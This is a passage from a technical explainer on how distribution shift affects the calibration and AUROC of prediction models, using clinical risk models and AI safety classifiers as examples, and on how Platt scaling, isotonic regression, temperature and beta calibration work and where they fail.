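AUROC can also be lower in deployment than in testing. A developer who tests a safety classifier on blatant requests and obviously harmless ones will get a higher AUROC than the classifier achieves on traffic full of borderline requests. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. Every model had a higher AUROC at the specialist oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the other centres (0.85 to 0.93). A difference of that size does not necessarily mean that the models were at fault at the other centres.

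### When the model is only approximately right

Few models predict the true probability for every combination of inputs. Most are calibrated, at best, on average over the cases that share a score, and that average depends on the mix of those cases.

In the chatbot example, the high band contained 2,500 requests in English, of which 96% were positive, and 1,000 in other languages, of which 60% were positive. Overall, 86% were positive. If the band instead contains 1,000 requests in English and 2,500 in other languages, it has 960 + 1,500 positives, or 70%. The score of 0.86 is now too high, even though the positive rate within each group is the same as before.

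Whether this is called covariate shift or concept shift depends on which features the analyst has. The chance of the event given the band and the language is the same as before, so an analyst who records the language would call it covariate shift. An analyst who sees only the band would call it concept shift, because the chance of the event given the band alone has changed.

A change in the mix of cases can also expose existing errors. Suppose a model gives one kind of case a probability of 0.30 when the true probability is 0.60. These cases add only 0.003 to the expected calibration error if they make up 1% of the test set, but 0.12 if they make up 40% of the deployment population.

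An approximate model's predictions can be far off in a new population. The eFalls model was built from Welsh health records to predict which people aged 65 or over would need emergency hospital care for a fall within a year. Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults within mental health*, applied it unchanged to 32,410 people aged 18 to 65 in the care of a mental health and learning disability trust in northern England. The AUROC was 0.78, but there were 1.6 times as many falls as the model predicted.

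The base-rate formula would have made this worse. Falls were less common in the new population (2.1%) than in the development data (4.9%), so the formula would have lowered every probability. But the model's inputs include age, so its predictions were already lower for the new population. They were too low, averaging about 1.3%.

An earlier test of eFalls on 81,685 people in Bradford found the opposite error, with fewer than half the predicted number of falls and an AUROC of 0.83. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features that predict falls in older people have different weight in younger people. If so, people with the same features would have a different chance of falling, and the difference between the populations would not be only in their mix of features. Miscalibration in a new population shows that the model is wrong there, but we can't tell from it whether the model was always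 wrong about such people or the relationship between features and outcome changed.

### The model-based ROC curve

When AUROC drops in a new population, the cases may be harder to separate or the model's probabilities may be wrong. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) proposes a way to distinguish these explanations. The model-based curve is the ROC curve that the model would have in the new population if its probabilities were correct there.

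The analyst first draws a ROC curve from the predicted probabilities alone, ignoring the outcomes. A case with a probability of 0.30 counts as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative. The analyst then compares this curve with the ordinary ROC curve, which uses the real outcomes. Both curves come from the same cases, so the mix of cases cannot explain a gap between them.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single predictor, X, which follows a standard normal distribution in the development population. In that population, the true logit and the model's predicted logit both equal X. The table shows the results for four new populations. The model-based values follow from the definition, because the model-based curve in this example depends only on the spread of X.

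| New population | AUROC | Model-based AUROC | Still calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as development | 0.740 | 0.740 | Yes |
| X half as spread out | 0.641 | 0.641 | Yes |
| X half as strongly related to the outcome | 0.641 | 0.740 | No |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 | No |

The two middle populations have the same AUROC, but the model's probabilities need no correction in one and are too extreme in the other. A developer who looked only at AUROC could not tell the two populations apart.

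The method also detects the chatbot classifier's inflated probabilities. If the classifier assigns the bands probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the fractional counts give a model-based AUROC of 0.70, while the actual AUROC is 0.825.

Comparing the model-based and actual ROC curves is much less sensitive to an error that shifts every logit by the same amount. In simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, the two curves stayed very close when this error was up to half a logit. Even the chatbot's fall from a 50% to a 1% base rate, which puts every logit off by 4.6, separates the curves only moderately. The model-based AUROC is 0.77 and the actual AUROC is 0.825, although the classifier predicts 3,250 positives when there are 100. The analyst therefore also has to check the average prediction against the base rate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that if these match and the two curves coincide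 in the whole population, the model is calibrated at every score.

This result leads to a statistical test that needs no bins or smoothing. The analyst simulates outcomes many times from the stated probabilities to see how far the total and the curve would stray by chance, then combines the two comparisons into one P value. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and an S-shaped error, the test detected the miscalibration more than 99% of the time. A standard test of the calibration intercept and slope detected it 22% of the time, because the errors on either side balanced. But the P value, like that of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, doesn't give the size or direction of the error, so the plot of the two curves is more informative.

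Adjusting for case mix can change how well a whole group of models appears to perform. Van Calster and colleagues report a study that tested 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials. The models' median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the trial data. After adjustment for patient characteristics, it was 0.68, so differences in case mix accounted for about a third of the drop. Trials tend to recruit patients who are similar to one another, which makes them hard to rank by risk.

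### When the chance of the event changes

How much concept shift harms a score depends on the form it takes.

The mildest difference shifts the true logit of every request by the same amount. Suppose the chatbot's operator relaxes its policy, which halves the odds that a request in any band counts as forbidden. The mix of requests stays the same, with 35%, 30% and 35% in the three bands. The true probabilities fall from 14%, 50% and 86% to 8%, 33% and 75%. The old score still ranks the bands correctly, and AUROC barely changes, from 0.825 to 0.822. But the score predicts 5,000 positives among 10,000 requests when there are 3,894.

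This resembles label shift, but under label shift the positives and negatives each keep their distribution over the bands, so AUROC stays the same. Here the mix of requests stays fixed, so the make-up of each class has to change, and AUROC can change with it. If the odds fell by a factor of 99 instead of 2, AUROC would be 0.77, even though no other ordering of the bands would be better.

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarize a study of 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

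| | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A change in the base rate alone can't explain these figures, because a smaller share of deaths would have lowered the average predicted risk, which instead rose. Patients became older and their EuroSCORE predicted risk rose, while the chance of death for a given patient fell. The researchers suggest that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare made surgeons more willing to operate on older, higher-risk patients.

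A change in the spread of the logits does more damage. Suppose forbidden requests become harder to recognize, so that every true logit is half what it was. The true probabilities are then 29%, 50% and 71%, while the score still gives 14%, 50% and 86%. AUROC falls to 0.69, although the bands are still in the right order. The predicted total of 5,000 positives is also still right, so counting the actual positives would not reveal the error. At the 20% threshold, the operator should block the low band too, because its true probability is now 29%, but its score of 14% is below the threshold.

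A calibration slope well below 1 is the usual sign of this fault. Van Calster and colleagues report that a model that predicts death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average AUROC of 0.77 and an average slope of 0.50.

| Measure | Average | Range to expect in a new group of patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed ÷ expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
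| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A hospital that adopted this model could expect the predicted risks to be too extreme, but could not know in advance whether they would be too high or too low overall. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, which concerns thyroid cancers that resist radioiodine treatment, reports an even larger gap between ranking and calibration. The paper's random forest had an AUROC near 0.90 at an outside hospital, but its calibration slope was 0.30 and 39% fewer events occurred than it predicted. Overfitting also produces slopes below 1, so a low slope alone doesn't prove that the relationship between features and outcome has changed.

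Adding a constant to every logit cannot correct their spread. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated a simultaneous change in case mix, event rate and the strength of a predictor. Models corrected with a constant alone had a median calibration slope of about 0.75.

The chance of the event given the features can change even when the patients don't, because people record features differently. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Van Calster and colleagues point out that more careful measurement can make calibration worse, because the model's weights were fitted to less careful measurements.

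What counts as the outcome can also differ between test data and deployment. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52. A model trained on one radiologist's labels would therefore look miscalibrated against another's.

A score can also cause concept shift when doctors act on it. If they treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the event, and the score appears to overestimate their risk. The score may still be right about what would have happened without treatment, but nobody can observe that outcome in patients who were treated.

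### Two groups that share a score

So far each change has affected all cases alike. Suppose instead that the operator uses the classifier for two services, a public chatbot and a company's internal assistant, each with 10,000 requests. Half of the public requests and 1% of the internal ones are positive. In both services, positives and negatives fall into the three bands in the usual proportions.

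The operator pools the labelled requests and gives each band its observed share of positives. The high band contains 3,500 public requests, 3,000 of them positive, and 1,050 internal requests, 60 of them positive. Its share of positives is therefore 3,060 out of 4,550, or 67%.

| Band | Pooled probability | Truth, public chatbot | Truth, internal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4% | 14% | 0.17% |
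| Medium | 25.5% | 50% | 1.0% |
| High | 67% | 86% | 5.7% |

The pooled probabilities are perfectly calibrated across all 20,000 requests, so a calibration plot of the pooled data would lie on the diagonal. Yet within each service, the probabilities are wrong for every band. The AUROC is 0.825 in each service and overall, so it doesn't reveal the errors either.

At the 20% threshold, the operator blocks the medium and high bands in both services. This is the best policy for the public chatbot, but on the internal assistant it costs ten times as much as blocking nothing.

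The score also misranks requests, but only between the services. It places an internal request in the high band, with a true risk of 5.7%, above a public request in the low band, with a true risk of 14%. If the classifier took the service into account and ranked all requests by their true probabilities, the overall AUROC would rise from 0.825 to 0.93. The operator can detect this loss only by comparing the existing score's AUROC with that of a better score.

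In the eFalls results, the AUROC was 0.78 for both men and women, but men had 1.2 times as many falls as the model predicted, and women had 2.1 times as many. The gap was much wider for people with a learning disability, which was not one of the model's 75 inputs.

| Group | People | Average predicted risk | Observed risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning disability | 1,771 | 1.6% | 9.2% | 0.71 |
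| No learning disability | 30,639 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.80 |

The model gave the two groups nearly the same average risk, although falls were more than five times as common among people with a learning disability. Raising everyone's predicted risk by 60% would correct the total, but people with a learning disability would still have about 3.6 times as many falls as predicted.

### Which changes affect what

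The table lists the results, including those for label shift, for a score that ranked the cases correctly to begin with.

| What changes | Order of cases | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Still right | Same | Lost |
| Mix of cases, exact model | Still right | Can rise or fall | Kept |
| Mix of cases, approximate model | Can get worse | Can rise or fall | Usually lost |
| Every logit, by the same amount | Still right | Little change if the move is small | Lost |
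| Spread of the logits shrinks | Still right | Falls | Lost |
| Each group's logits, by a different amount | Right within groups, can be wrong between them | Can stay the same | Lost for at least one group |

A model stays calibrated only if it is exact and nothing but the mix of cases changes. Its ranking of cases, or discrimination, survives more kinds of change because it depends on fewer things being right. Consistent with this, Van Calster and colleagues find that the calibration of clinical models is typically more vulnerable than their discrimination to differences between places and periods. Real populations usually undergo several of these changes at once.

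### Hospital models over nine years

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) observed this in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models, each with a different regression or machine learning method, that predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They then tested each model, unchanged, on patients from the following nine years.

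The models' AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimate mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury. If that had been the only change, the base-rate formula would have corrected the overestimate by lowering all the stated odds by about a fifth. But the relationships between the predictors and the outcome also changed, and these changes coincided with different patterns of error in different models. Later patients were also older on arrival, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

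In a parallel study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), the same team used admissions from 2006 to build models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, covers both outcomes and reports that ranking held up for every method but calibration deteriorated. In the mortality study, a changing mix of patients harmed the random forest, the neural network and one penalized form of logistic regression less than the other models.

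This agrees with the argument about approximate models. A flexible method can come closer to the true risk for each kind of patient, so its calibration depends less on the mix of patients. The evidence comes from one hospital system. Davis concludes that all types of models need regular checks, and regression models need them most often.

### Estimating a guardrail's errors on unfamiliar data

AI safety classifiers face larger differences between test data and deployment than a hospital does from one year to the next. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) study a case in which privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the requests a guardrail handles, so the operator cannot label them. They train a second model, a correctness estimator, to predict the probability that the guardrail's decision on a given request is right.

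The researchers collected 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), hidden instructions, harmless requests and mixtures of these. They trained each estimator on 12 datasets and tested it on the one held out, repeating this until every dataset had been held out once. Five types of estimator produced probabilities, and the table shows two of them, one built on Phi-4 and one on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are averages over the held-out datasets, except that the AUROC average excludes datasets on which the guardrail was always right or always wrong.

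| Guardrail | Error rate | AUROC, Phi-4 | ECE, Phi-4 | AUROC, Llama | ECE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.206 | 0.68 | 0.263 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.230 | 0.69 | 0.296 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.216 | 0.55 | 0.298 |

The best ECE of any pairing was 0.206. Assuming that every decision was correct would give an ECE equal to the guardrail's error rate, which was 0.31 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. For that guardrail, the best estimator reduced ECE only to 0.21.

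Faulkner and colleagues describe AUROC as high for all the estimators, which is fair for Phi-4, but Llama's 0.55 with Qwen3Guard is barely better than chance. An estimator using privacy-protecting fingerprints of the requests instead of their text did little better, with 0.57 for Granite Guardian and 0.58 for Qwen3Guard. The paper reports no AUROC or ECE for new requests from the familiar datasets, so its results don't show how much either measure worsened. They do show that an estimator can rank unfamiliar requests usefully and still make large errors in probability.

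The ranking had some practical value. Faulkner and colleagues used an estimator built on Qwen2.5 7B to rank Qwen3Guard's decisions by their estimated chance of being correct. If they accepted only the top 36% of decisions, 10% of those would be wrong, and if they accepted the top 60%, 20% would be wrong. About a third of all the decisions were wrong.

But finding the cut-off that gives a 10% error rate required labels for the held-out datasets. An operator who cannot read any requests has no such labels, and the stated probabilities are too inaccurate to replace them. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against treating the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production. They recommend using the scores to choose which decisions to accept and which to send to a stronger automated check.

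### When the ranking fails as well

Ranking often survives a move to new data, but not always. For the 104 cardiovascular models, about two thirds of the fall in median AUROC remained after adjusting for case mix. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review of kidney injury models that also found lower discrimination on external data. But it also describes one model for intensive-care patients that kept an AUROC above 0.80 both in a later period and at other sites.

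The coronary disease model had an AUROC of only 0.69 in Innsbruck, where its predicted risks were too high and too extreme. As with eFalls, the base-rate formula would have moved the probabilities in the wrong direction. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the development data (31%), so the formula would have raised risks that were already too high.

A model's ranking is most likely to worsen in deployment when it depends on something that merely accompanies the outcome in the development data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays, using a collection of 17,587 images from 6,768 patients. On a random part of that collection, the network had an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures from patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. Some of the drop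 occurred because this matching removed real evidence of a fracture, such as age and a recent fall.

The researchers then also matched the images on hospital routine, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order. AUROC fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Much of the network's ranking ability had apparently come from how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures. At a hospital that scanned everyone on the same machine with the same priority, that information would be missing, and recalibrating the scores could not restore it.

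## How Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling work, and what they cannot repair

These methods leave the trained model unchanged and fit a recalibration map, a function that turns each raw score into a new probability. The developer fits the map on labelled cases the model did not train on, because a flexible model separates its training cases better than new ones, which makes its scores look more reliable than they are. Throughout this section, the labelled cases and the new cases the model will score come from the same population.

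In the table, z is the logit of the raw score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a logit back into a probability.

| Method | New probability | What the fit chooses | Loss it minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Slope a and intercept b | Log loss |
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | Temperature T, above 0 | Log loss |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls | The position and height of every step | Squared error |

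### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) designed his method for support vector machines, whose outputs are not probabilities and can be any number, so it also works with a raw output in place of the logit z. It amounts to a logistic regression with the score as its only predictor.

The chatbot classifier gave its bands probabilities of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86, which have logits of −1.8, 0 and 1.8. When the base rate falls to 1%, the true logits are each 4.6 lower, at −6.4, −4.6 and −2.8. Given enough labelled requests from the new traffic, Platt scaling fits a slope of 1 and an intercept of −4.6, which gives the correct probabilities of 0.17%, 1.0% and 5.7%.

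When the labelled cases are few, the fit can go wrong. Suppose there are three positives, all with a score of 1, and three negatives, all with a score of −1. A steeper curve always lowers the log loss, so the best slope is infinite and every new case gets a probability of 0 or 1. To prevent this, the method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives:

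target for positives = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2)

target for negatives = 1/(N₋ + 2)

With three positives and three negatives, the targets are 0.8 and 0.2, and the fit has a slope of 1.4 and an intercept of 0. With 500 positives, their target is 0.998, so the softening hardly matters. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin et al., 2007) corrects the fitting procedure with a version that is sure to converge and avoids numerical difficulties.

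The curve has the right shape if the true logit is a straight-line function of the score. One such situation is when the scores of positives and of negatives follow normal distributions with the same variance v but different means, m₊ and m₋. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

(m₊ − m₋)/v × score − (m₊² − m₋²)/(2v),

and adding the logit of the base rate gives the true logit. With means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, the slope is 2 and the intercept is the logit of the base rate.

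If the variances differ, the log-odds include a squared term and the curve is wrong. Suppose the positives in this example have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A score of −5 is then 17 times as common among positives as among negatives, so risk rises again as scores fall toward the bottom of the range. No increasing function can represent that.

Platt scaling leaves some error when its assumed shape is only roughly right. It turns the classifier's inflated probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 into 0.19, 0.41 and 0.88, while the true shares at an even base rate are 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. The ECE falls from 0.447 to 0.053, but it cannot reach zero because no linear function of the logits matches all three shares.

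The results of Platt scaling also depend on whether the software gives it logits or probabilities. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave a calibrated score unchanged if the inputs are logits, but no slope and intercept do so if they are probabilities. For example, σ(5p − 2.5) barely changes 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86 but raises 0.01 to 0.08. The scikit-learn library uses the model's probabilities directly, according to *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods. In the benchmark's tests, this version did clearly worse than the one that uses logits.

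### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Among all functions with that property, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled cases. It does this with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which also produces the isotonic reliability curve described earlier.

Take five cases with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in order of score.

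1. Each case starts as its own group, so the shares of positives are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. The second group has a higher share than the third, so the algorithm merges them into a group of two with a share of ½.
3. The shares are now 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. They never fall, so the algorithm stops.

These shares are the new probabilities. A new case gets a value according to where its score falls among the old ones.

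The second and third cases are now tied, which raises AUROC. The three positives and two negatives form six pairs. Before the merger, the positive had the higher score in five of them, so AUROC was 5/6, or 0.83. The sixth pair is the one the algorithm merged. As a tie it counts as half, so AUROC is now 5.5/6, or 0.92. This gain comes from fitting to the labels of the same cases used to compute AUROC. On new cases, merging this range of scores improves the ranking only if risk falls as the score rises within the range, and it discards useful order if risk rises with the score.

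*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* states as a proposition that a non-decreasing map leaves AUROC unchanged. The proof does not cover ties, and the five cases are a counterexample to the proposition.

Isotonic regression can remove much of a score's detail by creating ties. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small language models to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number, on two multiple-choice tests. Across the 22 model-test combinations, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one level, so the scores could no longer rank the answers.

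A variant, centred isotonic regression, places each group's share at the middle of the group's scores and connects these points with straight lines. This removes most of the ties.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the intercept. It divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

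Temperature scaling is the right repair for a model that exaggerates or understates every logit by the same factor. The naive Bayes classifier that counted the same evidence twice had doubled every logit, giving probabilities of 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 restores 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. With four duplicates, the classifier counts the evidence five times, so the temperature has to be 5.

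Temperature scaling cannot change a probability of 0.5, because its logit is 0 and 0 divided by any temperature is still 0. It also cannot bring a probability above 0.5 down to 0.5 or lower. At a 1% base rate, the chatbot's medium band should fall from 50% to 1% and its high band from 86% to 5.7%, and no temperature can make either change.

The best temperature for that traffic is exactly 1. A higher temperature would move both bands towards 50%, which would improve the high band but worsen the low one. A lower temperature would do the reverse. The two effects on the log loss cancel at T = 1, so temperature scaling returns the original scores.

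Shen proves more generally that if a model's stated confidence is always above 0.5 but its accuracy is below 0.5, its ECE after any temperature scaling is still more than 0.5 minus its accuracy. Gemma 3 1B, for example, answered 25.5% of the questions on a school science test correctly, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.245.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
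|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, common misconceptions | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, science | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was 100, the highest that Shen's search allowed. A temperature that high puts nearly every confidence just above one half. Where accuracy was well above one half, as in the last row, temperature scaling could work as well as Platt scaling.

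Class weights cause the same problem, because they add a constant to every logit and temperature scaling cannot subtract it. This may explain why temperature scaling failed to correct tree-based models with class weights in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which compared recalibration methods on data about telephone customers who might cancel their contracts. Those models' probabilities clustered in two places.

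### Temperature with more than two classes

With several classes, temperature scaling divides the logits of all the classes by T and converts the results to probabilities that add up to 1. The classes keep their order within each case, so the predicted class stays the same. But scaling can change how the cases rank by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class.

| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 2 |
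|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.69, 0.31, almost 0 | 0.60, 0.40, almost 0 |
| Case B | 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 |

Case B is the more confident prediction at first, but case A becomes more confident than case B as the temperature rises. A higher temperature raises the probability of every other class relative to the leading one, and case B has two other classes with substantial probability while case A has one. This reversal cannot happen with only two classes, because the other class's probability is always one minus the confidence.

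*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes the effect of temperature scaling as "a cloud rather than a curve", because answers that start with the same confidence can end up with different ones. The paper studies Laya, a model that picks from a list of options. On lists of eleven or more options, Laya's median confidence was 0.999 before scaling. After temperature scaling, the middle 80% of its confidences ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. A Platt map fitted on the confidence alone, with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45, instead gave every answer that started at 0.999 the same new confidence, about 0.78.

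With more than two classes, temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. Any improvement comes from the probabilities of the other classes, which the confidence alone does not include.

### Beta calibration as a middle course

Beta calibration gives the map one more parameter than Platt scaling:

new logit = a log(p) − b log(1 − p) + c

Here p is the raw probability, and a and b must not be negative. If a equals b, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on logits. If they differ, the map can bend more near 0 than near 1, or the reverse. The formula is exact when the scores of positives and of negatives each follow a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1.

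Beta calibration with a = 28, b = 0.39 and c = 0.26 recovers the true shares for the inflated probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which Platt scaling could not do. This exact fit is unremarkable, because three parameters can often fit three bands exactly. With a continuous score, beta calibration is attractive because it can correct lopsided errors while remaining smooth, and it creates no ties as long as a or b is above zero.

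### No map of the score adds information

As the proof for AUROC showed, a strictly increasing map can't improve the ranking. Berta and colleagues state more broadly that no map of the score can reduce what they call the refinement error, the part of a model's expected loss that would remain even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. A one-to-one map leaves this error unchanged, and a map that merges scores can increase it.

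For the three bands at an even base rate, the refinement error in the Brier score is 0.161. Recalibration can lower the Brier score of the inflated probabilities from 0.428 to 0.161, but no further.

A recalibrated score can therefore be well calibrated and still be useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling reduced Gemma 3 1B's ECE on the science test to 0.030, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.516 for this task. Users could learn little more from the new probabilities than that the model is right about a quarter of the time. Shen also used the 200 calibration questions for each test to look for a confidence threshold above which a model could answer alone with a guaranteed error rate of at most 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none had one when the limit was 10%.

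A calibration map also assigns the same probability to all cases with the same score. In the chatbot's high band, 96% of the English requests and 60% of the others were positive, but each method assigns both groups 0.86. Likewise, the two services with different base rates were each still miscalibrated even though the pooled score was perfectly calibrated.

To separate such groups, the map needs more than the score. If it also received the language, the mean squared error within the high band would fall from 0.122 to 0.096. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, look for groups without naming them in advance. They cluster cases by the model's internal representation and fit a separate map for each cluster. For a new case, they mix the maps according to how close the case is to each cluster. Each cluster has fewer labelled cases than the whole sample, so a penalty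 keeps its map close to the map for all cases. On six tabular datasets and several image and text datasets, this method matched or beat the strongest single maps on log loss and Brier score, with the most consistent gains on the tabular data.

### Isotonic regression and small samples

In the five-case example, isotonic regression gave one case a probability of 0 and two cases a probability of 1. Five cases are too few to justify such certainty, but isotonic regression has no equivalent of Platt scaling's softened targets to prevent it.

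Suppose the score is worthless and every case has a true risk of 50%. Isotonic regression gives the lowest-scoring labelled case a probability of 0 if it is negative, and the highest-scoring one a probability of 1 if it is positive. At least one of these happens three times out of four, whatever the sample size. The share of new cases affected shrinks as the sample grows, because on average only about two labelled cases get a probability of 0 or 1. With 20 labelled cases, roughly one new case in ten will also get one of these probabilities, and with 10,000 hardly any will.

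Even a few such cases can greatly increase the log loss. Berta and colleagues found that, across 832 combinations of model and dataset, isotonic regression improved the average Brier score by 0.002 but worsened the average log loss by 0.16.

Venn–Abers prediction reduces the problem by running isotonic regression twice for each new case, adding the case to the labelled ones first as a negative and then as a positive. The two runs give the case probabilities p₀ and p₁, which the method combines into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For a new case that scores above all five in the example, p₀ is ⅔ and p₁ is 1, so the result is 0.75, whereas ordinary isotonic regression would give 1.

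Isotonic regression does not always overfit small samples. Shen's calibration sets had 200 questions each, and isotonic regression achieved about the same ECE as Platt scaling. The models used only about 20 different confidence levels, so many questions shared the same level and there was less noise to fit.

### What a method can guarantee for every population

Platt scaling works well if the true risk follows the fitted curve. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) asked what calibration guarantees are possible without any such assumption. They call a score approximately calibrated if, with high probability, its value is within a margin ε of the true frequency of the outcome among cases with that exact score. A method has a distribution-free guarantee if this holds for every population and every original score, with a margin that shrinks to zero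 as the number of labelled cases grows.

It can be proved that a method has such a guarantee only if its output takes at most countably many values, meaning that they could be listed one by one. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration all fail this condition because they map a continuous score one-to-one, which leaves it continuous.

1. If the stated probability is within ε of the true frequency, then the range from ε below it to ε above it contains the true frequency.
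2. With a continuous score, practically no two cases share a value. A finite sample therefore can't distinguish a population in which every score carries a 50% risk from one in which each exact score always has the same outcome, in a haphazard pattern.
3. In the haphazard population, the true frequency at each score is the outcome itself, 0 or 1, so the range has to contain the outcome. Since the sample can't rule this population out, the range has to contain the outcome in the 50% population too.
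4. There the outcome is a coin flip. A range that nearly always contains it has to stretch from 0 to 1, so ε can't shrink.

Binning avoids the difficulty. It sorts the labelled cases by score, divides them into, say, ten groups of equal size, and uses the observed share of positives in each group as that group's predicted probability. This leaves ten proportions to estimate, and the estimates improve with more data whatever the population looks like.

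Early guarantees for binning required one set of cases to choose the bin boundaries and another to estimate the outcome rate in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculated that the existing bound called for about 17,500 labelled cases to keep the estimates for ten bins within 0.1 of the true rates with 90% probability. They proved that a guarantee still holds when the same cases are used for both steps. On credit-default data with 1,000 labelled cases, reusing the cases put about 79% of test cases in bins whose stated probability was within 0.05 of the observed frequency, compared with 63% when they split the sample.

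The impossibility result is about the worst case. Real risks seldom jump haphazardly between neighbouring scores, and Platt scaling can be very accurate when they don't. The result also doesn't apply to the chatbot classifier, which has only three scores. However, a limited set of output values doesn't guarantee calibration by itself. Isotonic regression also produces a limited set of values, but some of its groups contain a single case.

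### The methods compared on real models

Berta and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in May 2026, covering nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, including 1,159 yes-or-no problems. They rank methods by the change in Brier score. The table gives the average improvement on the yes-or-no problems, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Classical tabular models (832) | Advanced tabular models (314) | Image models (13) |
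|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Binning, ten equal groups | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

The gains for tabular models are tiny, and every 95% interval includes zero. The methods' win rates are more informative. On the advanced tabular models, beta calibration beat a randomly chosen competitor more than 70% of the time, while making no adjustment did so less than half the time. For the image models, every method in the table helped. Across the three collections, the methods with the best win rates were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration, and an extension of Platt scaling that adds the squared term needed for unequal variances.

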